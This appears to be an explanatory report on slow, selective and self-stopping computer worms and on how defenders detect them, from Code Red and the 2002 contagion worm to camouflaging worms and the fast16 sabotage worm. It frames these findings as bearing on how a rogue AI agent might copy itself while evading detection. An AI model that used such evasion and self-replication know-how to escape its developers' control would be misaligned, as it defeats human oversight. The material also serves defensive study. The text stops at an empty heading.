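# Slow and selective computer worms: how long they stayed hidden, and what that implies for rogue AI agents

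## How worms spread and how they get noticed

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without its author directing each copy. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes it from a virus, which attaches itself to files and needs a user to do something before it can spread. Worms first became widely known in 1988, when the Morris worm, an experiment, got loose on the early internet. Most of the famous worms since then spread as fast as their design allowed, and people noticed them within hours or days. A few authors built worms that spread slowly, acted only on chosen machines, or stopped on a set date. How long those limits kept the worms hidden bears on a newer worry that a rogue AI agent (an AI system that acts and keeps itself running outside the control of its developers and operators) might copy itself with the same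 caution.

### Finding new machines

A worm has to find a machine before it can infect it. The simplest method is scanning, in which the worm tries addresses in order or at random and attacks any machine that answers. Other worms work from a list of targets. The worm's author may compile the list in advance, or the worm may get it from a server that keeps track of machines running a certain program, or from the computer it has just infected. The Morris worm used this last method because the internet of 1988 was so sparse that random guesses would nearly always have missed. Passive worms wait for other machines to contact them, or travel along connections that users make anyway, as in the "contagion" worm that researchers proposed in 2002.

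These methods disturb ordinary traffic to very different degrees. An infected machine that scans for targets contacts thousands of unfamiliar machines, which Weaver and colleagues call "highly anomalous behavior". A worm that finds its targets in information stored on the infected computer contacts machines already listed there, so each infected machine can look normal even when the network as a whole does not. A passive worm makes no new connections while it waits for targets.

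A worm that doesn't scan can still be noticed quickly. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a worm that stole the access tokens of developers who publish on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and used them to plant itself in more packages. It began on 4 August 2026. By the next day it had reached more than 430 packages, and several security companies had published analyses of it.

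### The logistic model

The standard model of a fast worm comes from Code Red, which attacked web servers running Microsoft's IIS software in July 2001. The first version spread slowly because of a bug that made every copy start its random-number generator from the same value and so probe the same list of addresses. A corrected version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted 359,104 infected machines within about 13 hours, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak.

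Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, explained that curve with one equation. Let N be the vulnerable population, meaning all the computers the worm is able to infect, and let a be the share of them that already carry it. Let K be the spread rate: the number of new computers one infected computer infects per unit of time while most of the vulnerable population is still clean. There are Na infected machines. Each would infect K others per hour, except that a share a of its hits land on machines that already have the worm, so only K(1 − a) of them count. In a short interval dt the number of new infections is

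N da = (Na) · K(1 − a) · dt

and dividing through by N and dt gives the logistic equation, long familiar from the study of epidemics:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

Its solution is a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))), where T is the time when half the population carries the worm. The infected share grows exponentially well before T and levels off well after it.

Staniford and colleagues fitted this curve to the hourly number of probes reaching one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and got a K of about 1.8 per hour and a T of 16:54 UTC. Moore and Shannon, using their own measurements from two other networks, saw exponential growth from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC and thought the model fitted reasonably. It fitted less well near the top of the curve, when owners were already repairing or isolating machines and the worm reached its programmed stop at midnight.

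The equation makes it easy to ask what a slower worm would do. Start with one infected machine among 360,000. The ratio of infected to clean machines begins at 1/(N − 1) and grows by a factor of e^(Kt), and half the population carries the worm when that ratio reaches 1. So the time to the halfway point is

t = ln(N − 1)/K = ln(359,999)/1.8 ≈ 12.8/1.8 ≈ 7.1 hours

Counting from 10:00 UTC, that gives 17:06, twelve minutes later than the fitted value. (So close a match owes something to luck. The start time is approximate, and the author may have begun with more than one machine.)

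If K is 1.8 per month, the same arithmetic gives 7.1 months. The worm is rare for most of that time, taking 4.6 months to reach 1 percent of the population, or 3,600 machines. With the same K, ten times as many vulnerable machines would add only 1.3 months.

But the model assumes that nobody patches anything and that an infected machine stays infected. This matters little over one afternoon, but it is a bad assumption over seven months. When Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001, K had fallen to about 0.7 per hour, although the code was the same. Staniford and colleagues inferred that a little under 40 percent of the vulnerable servers were left. Publicity presumably sped up those repairs, and a worm nobody knew about would get none. But people also update and replace computers for other reasons, so 7.1 months is a best case for the slow worm.

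### The reproduction number

The logistic model leaves out how long each copy survives. The reproduction number, R, accounts for this. It is the average number of further infections that one infection causes. Early in an outbreak, R is roughly K multiplied by the time a copy stays active. A Code Red infection that ran for a full day at 1.8 new infections per hour would cause about 43 others. At 1.8 per month, a copy that lasts two weeks would cause 0.84.

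In 2005 Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, worked out what follows from a number like that, using a branching process, the mathematics of family trees. They count generations instead of hours. The machines infected at the outset are generation zero, the machines those infect are generation one, and so on. Suppose each infected machine sends M probes before somebody removes it, and each probe has a probability p of hitting a vulnerable machine. The average number of offspring is then Mp, which is R. For Code Red, p was 360,000 divided by the 4.3 billion possible internet addresses, or one hit in about 11,930 probes. (At six probes a second, the rate they use for Code Red, this comes to 1.8 hits an hour, in agreement with the fitted K.)

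If I₀ machines start the outbreak, generation n has I₀Rⁿ members on average. When R is below 1, each generation tends to be smaller than the last, and the expected total number of infected machines is I₀(1 + R + R² + …) = I₀/(1 − R). The outbreak is certain to die out if and only if Mp is at most 1. For Code Red, this means that no infected machine can send more than about 11,930 probes. Sellke and colleagues tried a limit of 10,000, which makes R about 0.84. Ten initial infections then lead to an average total of about 60, with a 95 percent chance that the total is no more than 150. Individual outbreaks vary widely around the average. One of their simulated runs ended at about 300 machines and another at 55.

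A worm can die out before it causes an epidemic even if R is above 1. With R = 2, a worm released on a single machine dies out about one time in five, because the first few copies happen to find no new machines to infect.

Whether a worm spreads or dies out depends on the total number of probes each infected machine sends, not on how fast it sends them. Sellke and colleagues used this result to design a defence that caps the number of different addresses a computer may contact in a period such as a month, and checks any computer that reaches the cap. The same result means that each copy of a slow worm must survive longer. At 1.8 infections per month, a copy has to survive about 17 days on average just to replace itself, compared with 33 minutes for a Code Red copy.

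### How people notice a worm

Defenders noticed Code Red from its traffic. CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms*, a chronology by the internet-measurement centre where Moore and Shannon worked, records that two analysts at the security firm eEye received logs of the attacks on 13 July 2001, a day after the first version appeared, and took the program apart overnight. That version spread slowly but was still noticed, and its bug may even have helped the defenders, since every copy probed the same addresses in the same order. Suspicion of the second version began on mailing lists. These were still the main way of identifying large outbreaks in 2002, and Staniford and colleagues said the process took hours at a minimum.

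At Code Red's hit rate, a worm that scanned slowly on purpose would need about 21,500 probes a month, or 30 an hour, to make 1.8 infections a month. A defence that only limits machines to one new contact per second would never react to this, but anyone who counted contacts over a whole month would easily see it. Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of traffic from 1,645 computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and found that 97 percent of them contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, while the busiest contacted about 4,000. However, someone has to do the counting, and in 2002 scans were so common that most administrators ignored them.

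Worms also get noticed when they overload or crash computers. The Morris worm and Slammer, a very fast worm of 2003, carried no working payload, yet both overloaded computers. Code Red crashed printers, routers and DSL modems that it could not infect. Code Red II, a later and unrelated worm, worked properly only on Windows 2000 and crashed machines running Windows NT. Spreading more slowly reduces the load on a network, but it does not prevent crashes caused by programming errors.

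Security software catches many worms, usually after a person has identified the worm somewhere else. Much of this software compares files with signatures of known malware. Mail filters that rely on signatures therefore do little in the first minutes to hours of an outbreak, as Staniford and colleagues observed of the Nimda worm in September 2001. Other programs watch for unexplained changes to files and do not need a signature.

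Finally, a stray sample can expose a worm long after its release. Somebody uploads a suspicious file to an analysis service, or an automated system collects it, and an analyst eventually examines it. Often someone other than the victim raises the alarm. Mandiant, a security firm that investigates break-ins of all kinds, found that victims detected the intrusion themselves in 52 percent of its 2025 cases, outsiders told them in 34 percent, and the attackers announced themselves in 14 percent.

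### What an author can limit

A worm can be limited in its speed, its choice of targets or its lifetime, and it may have any of these limits without the others. Code Red, for example, had a shut-off date but no limit on its speed.

A throttle is a limit on how fast, how often or how far a worm copies itself. It lowers K, or lowers R directly if it caps the number of copies each infection may make. It affects detection mainly by making the worm's traffic sparser.

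A target check tests whether a worm should infect or act on a particular computer or network. If the check controls infection, the worm can infect fewer machines, so there are fewer on which it could cause a fault or leave a sample. But if the worm scans at random, fewer of its probes succeed, and it sends more of them for each machine it infects. A selective worm therefore does better if it can find targets without scanning at random.

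A kill date is a date after which the worm stops spreading or running. It limits how long the worm's activity can expose it, but it doesn't affect copies that a backup system or an antivirus company has already stored.

### Concealment time

Concealment time is the time from a worm's first known release, or its build date if the release date is unknown, to its public identification. It was about five days for the first version of Code Red, from 12 July 2001 to eEye's advisory on 17 July, and at most one day for ChainDrop.

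Defenders may hold a sample of malware long before it is publicly discovered. For *Needles in a Haystack* (2015), Graziano, Canali and colleagues searched the archive of Anubis, a public service that runs suspicious files in isolation and records what they do. They looked for 1,271 known files from twelve attack campaigns, most of which did not involve worms. For every campaign, at least one file had reached Anubis before the public discovery. They put the lead at one month for the Stuxnet worm, 23 months for the tools of the Equation group and 44 months for Regin, a spying toolkit. The lead varies between archives. Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, did the same search in its own collection. It had received its Equation samples 1,371 days before identification on average, about twice the Anubis lead, but its Red October samples only 68 days before, compared with eight months at Anubis.

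Analysts can have a copy of a file without recognising it as malicious, or recognise it as malicious without understanding its purpose. Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, had been detecting components of Red October long before its analysts worked out that they belonged to a spying campaign against diplomats, governments and research institutes. When Staniford and colleagues wrote about Nimda in 2002, the worm and its methods of spreading were well known, but researchers still could not rule out that it had further functions waiting for a trigger. Selective worms are harder to understand because they check whether they have reached a target, so an analyst who runs one on an ordinary computer may see it do nothing of interest.

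Security firms more often publish dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in one victim's network before detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for Mandiant's 2025 cases and 122 days for espionage, with nearly 400 days for a backdoor called BRICKSTORM. Concealment time covers the program everywhere, so a worm could have a short dwell time on every network it entered and still stay publicly unknown for years if each victim removed it and told nobody.

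The start date is often the least reliable part of a concealment time. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so a long intrusion can outlast the evidence of when it began. Investigators can fall back on the build date recorded in the file, but that date can be wrong. Graziano and colleagues describe four successive versions of one malicious program that all bore the date 20 June 1992. Concealment times can also be measured only for worms that have been found, so the known figures leave out whichever worms hid best.

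## The 2002 contagion worm: spreading only inside normal traffic

In 2002 Staniford and colleagues thought that automatic detectors might one day pick up the unusual traffic of a fast worm, and they devoted a section of their paper to a worm that would not produce such traffic. This hypothetical worm waits until the infected machine exchanges data with another machine for some ordinary reason, then copies itself over that connection. It never searches for victims. They called this contagion because a disease also spreads through its hosts' ordinary contacts.

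A year later Weaver and colleagues conceded that a contagion worm might be a virus under their own definitions, because its spread depends on what users do. They still counted it as a worm, since no user has to open or start anything.

### Two flaws for the web, one for file sharing

The first example spreads over the web, where every connection joins a browser to a server, so a worm that travels only along these connections has to alternate between the two. An infected server infects a visitor's browser, which then infects the servers of other sites the visitor goes to. Because browsers and servers are different programs, the worm needs a flaw in a popular browser and another in a popular server. An infected site could infect its visitors with only the browser flaw, but they couldn't pass the worm on. If the worm had only the server flaw, it would spread no further than the sites the first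 infected user visited.

The worm spreads only over connections that users would have made anyway. Each transfer is slightly larger because it includes a copy of the worm, but the added size is negligible compared with a music file.

Staniford and colleagues did not consider the web version an especially grave threat. It needs two flaws, and it needs people to move between vulnerable sites often enough to connect them. People's browsing might connect sites much less well than links do, even if most web pages are only a few links apart, as some researchers had argued.

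File-sharing networks worried them more. KaZaA, a popular program of the time, let people download music and other files directly from each other's computers. Each copy of such a program acts as both client and server, and most people on a network tend to run the same program, so a worm might need only one flaw. Even a flaw that infects only the machine that opens a connection could work. It would be useless to a worm that has to spread fast, but a contagion worm can wait for other machines to connect. Security products also did little to monitor file-sharing traffic, and people swapping pirated music or pornography might not want to report that their computers were behaving oddly.

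### The estimate of 9 million machines

To see how far such a worm might spread, Staniford and colleagues used a record of traffic entering and leaving a large university's network in November 2001. The record covered KaZaA and Morpheus, two programs built on the same software, FastTrack. They counted only connections that both sides had properly opened and closed, which excludes failed scans. About 5,800 university machines made 5 to 10 million connections a day. Over the month, they exchanged data with about 9 million different remote addresses (9,127,468, according to slides for a talk that Staniford and colleagues prepared in April 2002).

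If all 5,800 university machines had carried the worm at the start of the month, and one flaw had worked on every client, all 9 million remote machines would have had contact with an infected machine by the end of the month. This estimate counts contacts and doesn't model an epidemic, because it leaves out any spread from the remote machines.

The weakest part of the scenario seems to be how the infection starts. Staniford and colleagues supposed that an attacker would pick a university with poor monitoring and infect its KaZaA machines by noisy scanning from inside. Contagion is meant to avoid such scanning, even on a single network.

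But the estimate depends less on this than it seems to. On average, each university machine met at least 1,570 remote addresses that month, or 52 a day. If every machine on the network met others at that rate, and each meeting passed on the worm, K would be about 2.2 per hour, which is higher than Code Red's 1.8. The logistic model then gives the time for a single infected machine to grow to half the population:

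t = ln(9,127,467)/52 per day ≈ 16/52 ≈ 0.3 days, or about 7 hours

Home users in 2001 probably made far fewer contacts than students on a university network. With a tenth as many contacts, the worm takes three days, and with a hundredth as many it takes a month. All three times are too short, because the model lets any machine contact any other at any time, whereas real users switch their computers off and tend to trade with people who share their tastes. Even so, a contagion worm could spread very fast on a busy file-sharing network, because it moves as fast as the traffic that carries it.

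Staniford and colleagues also expected the real spread to be faster than their estimate, because each remote machine would start infecting others as soon as it caught the worm, including machines that never connected to the university. They wrote in the slides that the spread would take much less than a month.

The assumption of a single flaw is harder to defend. Morpheus moved to different software in early 2002, before the paper appeared, and the trace could not separate its users from KaZaA's, so the estimate describes a population that had already split. A suitable flaw was found later. Tenable's *FastTrack (FT) Crafted Packet Handling Remote Overflow* (2003), an entry in a catalogue of software flaws, dates its publication to 26 May 2003 and lists no known exploit. INCIBE's *CVE-2003-0397* (2003) names one affected version of KaZaA and says others might be affected. Staniford and colleagues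 were therefore right to expect a flaw of this kind, but it is unclear how many of the clients it would have affected.

Counting addresses can also misstate the number of computers. A dial-up user could appear under a new address at each session, which inflates the count, and several computers in one household or office could share an address, which deflates it. Sharing was common on KaZaA a few years later. Shin, Jung and Balakrishnan (2006), in *Malware Prevalence in the KaZaA File-Sharing Network*, found that 68 percent of the search responses they collected in February 2006 and 52 percent of those in May involved machines behind shared addresses. *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems* put KaZaA's active users at more than 3 million on a typical day, which fits either 9 million different people over a month or a smaller group whose addresses kept changing. Staniford and colleagues knew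 about both errors and still thought 9 million computers a reasonable estimate.

They also acknowledged that they didn't know how many machines ran KaZaA. Its distributors claimed more than 30 million downloads, but some of those were repeats or abandoned copies, and other people had got the program elsewhere. Nor did they know whether the university's machines were typical, or how much machines within a site traded with each other. Most remote machines had connected to only one or two university machines, while a few had connected to a great many, in a distribution close to a power law. In theory, infections can spread easily through a network with such hubs. They warned that the theory might not apply, because the university's own machines did not follow the same distribution.

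### What could still detect it

Counting the addresses each machine contacts would do little to detect this worm, because it spreads only inside normal traffic, so an infected machine would contact as many addresses as a clean one. An average KaZaA machine contacted 1,570 addresses in a month. That is far more than nearly every computer at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory contacted, but well below the cap of 10,000 that Sellke and colleagues later tried.

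Staniford and colleagues saw two other possible ways to detect the worm. One was a monitor built for the particular protocol, which could recognise an abnormal request or response within an otherwise normal connection. As far as they knew, nobody had made one for KaZaA. The other was a file-integrity checker such as Tripwire, which reports unexpected changes to a computer's files. They said only that this "might" find the worm, and the version of Tripwire they cited was for servers, whereas people mostly ran KaZaA on their desktops. If somebody did detect a contagion worm early, analysts could have more time to study it than they would with a fast worm.

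Inspecting what a connection carries can work very well against ordinary malware. Kalafut, Acharya and Gupta (2006), in *A Study of Malware in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, monitored two file-sharing networks for more than a month. On Limewire, 68 percent of the downloadable programs, archives and office documents contained malware, compared with 3 percent on OpenFT. Limewire's own filter caught about 6 percent of the malicious responses. A filter that blocked the file sizes typical of the most common malware would have caught more than 99 percent, with few false alarms. It would have worked because three malicious programs accounted for nearly all the infected responses, and because people already had signatures for them. A new and rare worm would meet neither condition.

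Another approach is to monitor the program instead of the network. *A First Look at Peer-to-Peer Worms* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2005) studied a network in which a few "guardian" machines run their file-sharing software under close monitoring. A guardian detects when outside data takes control of the program, whatever the traffic looks like, and sends a warning to neighbouring machines, which protect themselves and pass it on. This monitoring slows a machine a great deal, so only a small share of machines could be guardians.

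The simulated worm actively contacts every neighbour listed on an infected machine, so it is related to the contagion worm but is not one. The worm and the warning travel at the same speed, so a machine is infected if there is no guardian on the shortest path to it from the starting point. When 5 percent of machines are guardians, the chance that a path has none is about 60 percent for ten machines (0.95¹⁰) and about 36 percent for twenty, so longer paths favour the defence. In simulations of up to 40,000 machines, the infected share fell as the network grew and rose when each machine had more neighbours. Networks with a few very well-connected machines fared worst, although putting more of the guardians on those machines helped.

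A contagion worm should do worse than this against guardians, because it has to wait for people to connect, while a warning can go out at once. A single detection could therefore protect much of the network before the worm reached it. The guardians' advantage would be smaller on a network as busy as the one in the university trace.

Other researchers looked for statistical traces in the traffic. Chen and Gray (2006), in *Simulating non-scanning worms on peer-to-peer networks*, simulated three ways a worm could spread without scanning and tested a detector that looks for abrupt changes in network measurements. In 2014 Luo, Xiao and colleagues, in *Modeling and Defending against Adaptive BitTorrent Worms in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, modelled a worm with an adjustable throttle. BitTorrent clients normally ask a coordinating server for other users' addresses at regular intervals, and the worm makes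 extra requests of the same kind. In simulation, the server could detect the worm from the irregular timing of these requests, even though the worm limited them. A strict contagion worm would make no extra requests, so this result applies only to worms that imitate normal traffic.

### Passive worms outside the laboratory

The passive worms that people released needed a user's help. Gnuman answered every search it received on the Gnutella file-sharing network with a copy of itself, and infected a machine only if somebody ran that copy. Help Net Security's *"Worm" Crawls Into The KaZaA Network* describes Benjamin, which Kaspersky announced as the first malicious program to spread through KaZaA. Benjamin repeatedly placed copies of itself in a folder that other users could download from. Weaver and colleagues also mention CRClean, which its author never released and which would have infected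 machines without anyone's help. It was meant to wait for an attack from a machine carrying Code Red II, then attack that machine in return, remove Code Red II and install itself.

Thommes and Coates, in *Epidemiological Models of Peer-to-Peer Viruses and Pollution*, worked out in 2005 how programs like Benjamin spread. In their model a user downloads an infected file, opens it after a delay, shares c infected copies under various names, and eventually notices and deletes them. In the simplest version, where users open everything they download, their equations imply a reproduction number early in an outbreak of roughly

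R ≈ α · c · d · L

where d is the number of times per day that users download an average file, L is the number of days before an infected user cleans up, and α measures how readily users choose an infected file compared with a clean one. (This leaves out the single copy that a user may share before opening it.) More copies under attractive names raise R, while wary users lower it.

Shin and colleagues searched KaZaA for 71 known malicious programs and their variants, and found that 12.6 percent of the machines they saw in February 2006 were sharing infected files. In May the figure was 13.0 percent, but they found only 4.8 percent of February's infected machines still infected then. Some of the others had probably changed address, but the steady total suggests that new infections were replacing old ones about as fast as they disappeared. Although these programs spread through ordinary downloads,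 security firms knew about them and had published descriptions of more than 200. Even when a program's method of spreading doesn't expose it, what it does with a machine can. About 70 percent of the infected machines were also on public blacklists of spam senders.

Luo and colleagues wrote in 2014 that passive worms were hard to detect but had done limited damage because they spread slowly. That fits programs that wait for somebody to open a file, but it is less clearly true of the 2002 design, which doesn't need anyone to open one.

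Gumblar, an attack on websites in 2009, comes closest to the web version. Infected sites attacked their visitors' computers, and the malware, as Kaspersky described, then stole any passwords the visitors used to manage their own websites. The attackers' automated system used those passwords to infect more sites. Gumblar thus alternated between servers and browsers, as Staniford and colleagues had imagined, but it used stolen passwords instead of a server flaw, and central machines, rather than visitors' browsing, directed its spread. It was also conspicuous. Virus Bulletin's *Gumblar compromise growth continues* (2009) cites estimates that it accounted for more than 40 percent of infected web pages in one week of May. Molsner's *Automated infection system* (2010) put the number of compromised web servers at 70,000 or more.

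None of these studies describes a released worm that exploited flaws automatically and travelled only over connections that users had made anyway. Research on passive worms has largely relied on models and simulations. *Simulating Worm Propagation in Interconnected Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2018), for example, found that a worm from an unprotected network could infect every machine in a linked network that did not respond. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has built one, because the surveys of KaZaA and Limewire looked for malware that security firms had already identified and would have missed a contagion worm that nobody had recognised.

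## Worms designed to stop: expiry dates and the 2005 study of self-stopping worms

The contagion worm was meant to avoid detection by spreading only inside normal traffic. A worm's author can also limit how long it spreads, by giving it a kill date or by having each copy stop once most of the vulnerable machines are infected.

### Early kill dates

Each copy of Code Red checked the date and spread only during the first 19 days of each month, so nearly all the copies stopped spreading at midnight UTC at the end of 19 July 2001. But each copy took the date from the infected machine's clock, and some of those clocks were wrong. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the machines with wrong clocks kept the worm alive until 1 August, when the schedule allowed it to spread everywhere again.

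A few surviving copies would have been enough to restart the outbreak. With about 144,000 servers still vulnerable and K down to 0.7 per hour, the logistic model gives ln(144,000)/0.7, or about 17 hours, for a single copy to reach half of them, and about 10 hours for a hundred copies. Code Red kept returning every month, and Staniford and colleagues could not explain why it grew stronger each time. Over several months, they counted 139,000 different machines attacking the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory with it.

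Code Red II had a permanent kill date. Its author released it on 4 August 2001, and it died out as designed on 1 October, after 125,000 different infected machines had attacked the same laboratory. Wrong clocks undermine a permanent stop less than a monthly one. A machine whose clock is behind can still infect others after the kill date, but a new copy on a machine with the right date stops at once, and no later date restarts it.

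Welchia, a worm of August 2003, removed another worm called Blaster and tried to patch the machines it entered. It deleted itself in early 2004. Peter Szor's *Strategies of Computer Worms* (2005) reproduces counts from a decoy computer that the researcher Frederic Perriot ran on a home-broadband network. About 30,000 different machines had attacked the decoy by the time Welchia began to delete itself, and then the attacks dropped suddenly. A second version of Welchia appeared in late February 2004, set to run for three more months.

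Many worms did not stop when their authors intended. Szor observed that the code that managed a worm's lifetime often had bugs, so the worm ran indefinitely. Other people also removed the time limits from existing worms and released the altered copies, which the original authors could not control.

None of these dates kept a worm secret. eEye had published its advisory on Code Red two days before the worm first stopped spreading, and Perriot's decoy had been recording Welchia for more than four months when the worm deleted itself. A kill date can help conceal a worm only if nobody has noticed the worm by then. Stuxnet was much stealthier, so its kill dates are a better test of whether they aid concealment.

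### How a copy can tell that the outbreak is nearly over

An expiry date is a crude way to stop a worm, because its author has to guess in advance how long it will need. In *Self-Stopping Worms*, Ma, Voelker and Savage (2005) studied worms whose copies determine when to stop as they spread. They observed that defenders usually find infected machines because those machines keep scanning, often long after few targets remain. If every copy stopped scanning once the worm had reached most of its targets, defenders would lose that clue, and the infected machines could remain unnoticed and available for later use.

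The copies don't need to communicate to do this. As in the logistic model, the share of hits wasted on already infected machines equals the infected share of the population, a. Wasted hits are therefore rare at the start and make up nine in ten when 90 percent of the population is infected. Many worms already check whether a machine is infected, since infecting it twice could crash it. A copy can use the same check to detect that it keeps hitting infected machines, which indicates that the outbreak is nearly complete. Ma and colleagues concluded that this way of stopping would be trivial to add to existing worms and would need no extra network traffic.

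Under one rule in the 2005 study of self-stopping worms, a copy of the worm stops after an average of k wasted hits. The study predicted that the worm would reach 80 percent of the vulnerable population when k is 1, 94 percent when it is 2, and 98 percent when it is 3.

These figures follow from a short calculation. Every copy except the first comes from one successful hit, and every copy also makes k wasted hits on average before it stops. The whole outbreak therefore involves k + 1 hits for each infected machine, or (k + 1)a hits for each vulnerable machine. If the hits land at random, the share of machines that none of them reaches is e raised to minus that number:

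1 − a = e^(−(k + 1)a)

The solutions for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.80, 0.94 and 0.98. With k = 1, the worm misses a fifth of its targets because some copies stop too soon. When only 10 percent of the population is infected, one hit in ten already lands on an infected machine, and each such hit stops a copy from spreading while most machines are still clean. The same equation describes how many people never hear a rumour if those who spread it lose interest after telling it to someone who already knows.

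The rule hardly slows the worm at first, because wasted hits are rare. With Code Red's K of 1.8 per hour, 360,000 vulnerable machines and k = 1, the worm in the model takes 7.4 hours to infect half the population, compared with 7.1 hours for a worm that never stops. At the peak, about 31 percent of the vulnerable machines are scanning. This share falls below 1 percent in less than 12 hours, and the last copy stops after about 19 hours. An average copy scans for only 67 minutes. With k = 3 it scans for 2.2 hours, so the wider coverage roughly doubles each machine's exposure.

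### What stopping does not hide

The study covers how defenders find infected machines after an outbreak, but not the chance that they notice the worm while it is still spreading. People suspected the second version of Code Red within a day, and a self-stopping worm that spread as fast would be about as conspicuous. It would probably be public knowledge before its last copy stopped, so the stopping rule does little to keep the worm hidden for longer.

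Even the infected machines are less well hidden than they may seem. At Code Red's hit rate of one in about 11,930 probes, an average copy under the k = 1 rule makes two hits and sends about 24,000 probes before it stops. A monitor that covered one internet address in every 256 would receive about 93 of them. Its logs would contain most of the infected addresses, though some would soon be out of date. The average copy also sends more than twice the limit of 10,000 probes that Sellke and colleagues tried, so that limit would stop this worm too.

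The model also excludes faults on the infected machine. A bug like the one that made Code Red II crash Windows NT machines exposes a worm even if it later stops scanning. A worm that reaches 98 percent of a large population runs on machines with many more unusual configurations than one that infects a few chosen machines, so it is more likely to cause a crash that somebody investigates.

The study also doesn't cover what the infected machines do after they stop spreading the worm. For the worm's author to use them, they have to receive instructions or act at a preset time, and either may produce traffic that somebody notices. Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002 that a worm able to accept updates from its author would remain a threat even after owners had removed most copies. But a worm that has stopped spreading can't replace the copies it loses, so its author's stock of machines slowly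 shrinks. Restarting the spread to replenish that stock would bring back the scanning that the stopping rule was meant to end.

### Worms that vary their scanning

Later researchers considered worms that keep scanning without letting the total volume of scans rise as the outbreak grows. They had in mind a real worm, Atak, which went dormant when it found signs that security software might detect it. In *On Detecting Camouflaging Worm*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2006) modelled a worm that hides its growth all the time. It estimates how many machines it has infected, partly from the same wasted hits that Ma and colleagues used. As that number rises, each copy becomes less likely to scan at any given moment, so the number of machines scanning at once varies around a level the worm's author chooses.

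This changes the arithmetic of the outbreak. If about M machines are scanning at any time, new infections arrive at a rate of

N da/dt = K · M · (1 − a)

so growth is fastest at the start and there is no exponential phase. Infecting half the population takes N ln 2/(KM). With Code Red's figures and M = 1,000, that is about 139 hours, or nearly six days, compared with seven hours for Code Red itself. Detectors that look for exponential growth in the number of scanning machines find none.

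Yu and colleagues proposed detecting the worm by the rhythm of its scanning traffic instead of the volume. The worm keeps correcting its scanning, so the traffic rises and falls repeatedly, and they argued that this pattern is unavoidable. Their detector counts the different addresses that scan a network of monitors in each short interval and measures how strongly the counts vary at each frequency. It then divides the geometric mean of those strengths by their arithmetic mean. The result, called spectral flatness, is 1 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 0 when a few dominate. The detector raises an alarm when flatness falls below a threshold. For ordinary scanning traffic on twelve ports (the numbered channels that different internet services use), average flatness ranged from 0.45 to 0.95, and the simulated worms scored much lower.

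They tested it by adding simulated worms to real scanning records from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects firewall logs from volunteers. They compared it with three older methods, after tuning all of them to similar false alarm rates.

| Detection method | Worms detected | Vulnerable machines infected by then | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth trend | 0% | 100% | never |
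| Average volume | 14% | 7.5% | 31 hours |
| Variance | 48% | 14.4% | 39 hours |
| Spectral flatness, no worm examples | 96.4% | 4.4% | 28 hours |
| Spectral flatness, trained on worm examples | 99.3% | 2.8% | 24 hours |

The 96.4 percent figure better indicates how the detector would perform against a new worm, because that version was trained only on ordinary traffic. However, all the test worms came from one model, and the detector was designed around that model's rhythm. The 2.8 percent share is still about 10,000 machines in a population the size of Code Red's. But if these results hold outside the simulation, this kind of camouflage hides an outbreak for about a day. Many of the same researchers returned to the problem in *Modeling and Detection of Camouflaging Worm* (2011).

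Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Self-disciplinary worms and countermeasures*, studied the wider class of worms that adapt their spreading to lower the risk of detection and so infect more computers. They modelled the contest as a game in which the worm's author and the defender each take the other's strategy into account. Defences based on the volume or variance of traffic were not effective against these worms. The researchers recommended combining detection with forensic analysis, the examination of evidence after an attack, and tested different combinations for different worms on real traffic. Forensic analysis doesn't depend on catching the worm at its busiest, so a worm gains less by spreading its activity over a longer time.

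### How slowly a scanning worm would have to go

These detectors look for an outbreak across the whole internet. A detector can also watch individual computers on one network, regardless of how many infections there are elsewhere. Li, Sisodia and Stafford, in *On the Detection of Smart, Self-Propagating Internet Worms*, built one called SWORD, which relies on the fact that every scanning worm has to contact new addresses. One part learns how quickly a normal computer contacts a series of new addresses and raises an alarm when a computer does so too quickly. The other learns how long a computer normally stays active between quiet periods and raises an alarm when one stays active too long. A worm that slows down to avoid the first alarm tends to fill the quiet periods and set off the second.

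Li and colleagues tested SWORD on traffic from four real networks, adding simulated worms and running each trial for up to an hour. At a setting that produced two false alarms an hour, SWORD detected ordinary worms scanning at 0.05 addresses per second in every case except one computer on a wireless network. On the other three networks, it needed an average of 22 to 25 scans to detect them. Another detector, TRW, caught some slower worms on two of the networks, but a worm can evade it by also contacting machines that are sure to answer. They then tried worms that ran their own copy of SWORD and held back whenever a scan would set it off. Worms without the detector's exact settings never averaged more than 0.03 scans per second. Worms with those settings reached nearly ten times that rate on the wireless network, although SWORD generally caught them more often.

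At 0.03 scans per second, a worm still sends about 78,000 probes in a month. With Code Red's hit rate, K is about 6.5 per month, and the logistic model gives roughly two months to infect half of 360,000 machines. This is the fastest such a worm could spread, since SWORD caught some of the worms that scanned at this speed, and patching would slow the rest. Even so, a detector that performs very well over an hour may only slow an outbreak from seven hours to two months.

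Counting over a longer period closes much of this gap. A computer that probes 0.03 new addresses per second contacts about 2,600 a day, so it would reach Sellke and colleagues' limit of 10,000 in just under four days.

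## fast16: a sabotage worm built in 2005 and identified in 2026

A worm that stays inside one organisation's network sends nothing to monitors on the wider internet, so a detector like the one Yu and colleagues tested would never receive its traffic. One such worm was built in 2005 to falsify the results of engineering simulations. The first public description came in April 2026, in SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), which explained how the worm spread and what sort of program it tampered with. SentinelLABS, the research group of the American security company SentinelOne, named the worm after fast16.sys, the component that does the tampering. Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May, identified the simulations as models of high explosives compressing uranium, as they do in a nuclear weapon.

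### One spreading module and no software flaw

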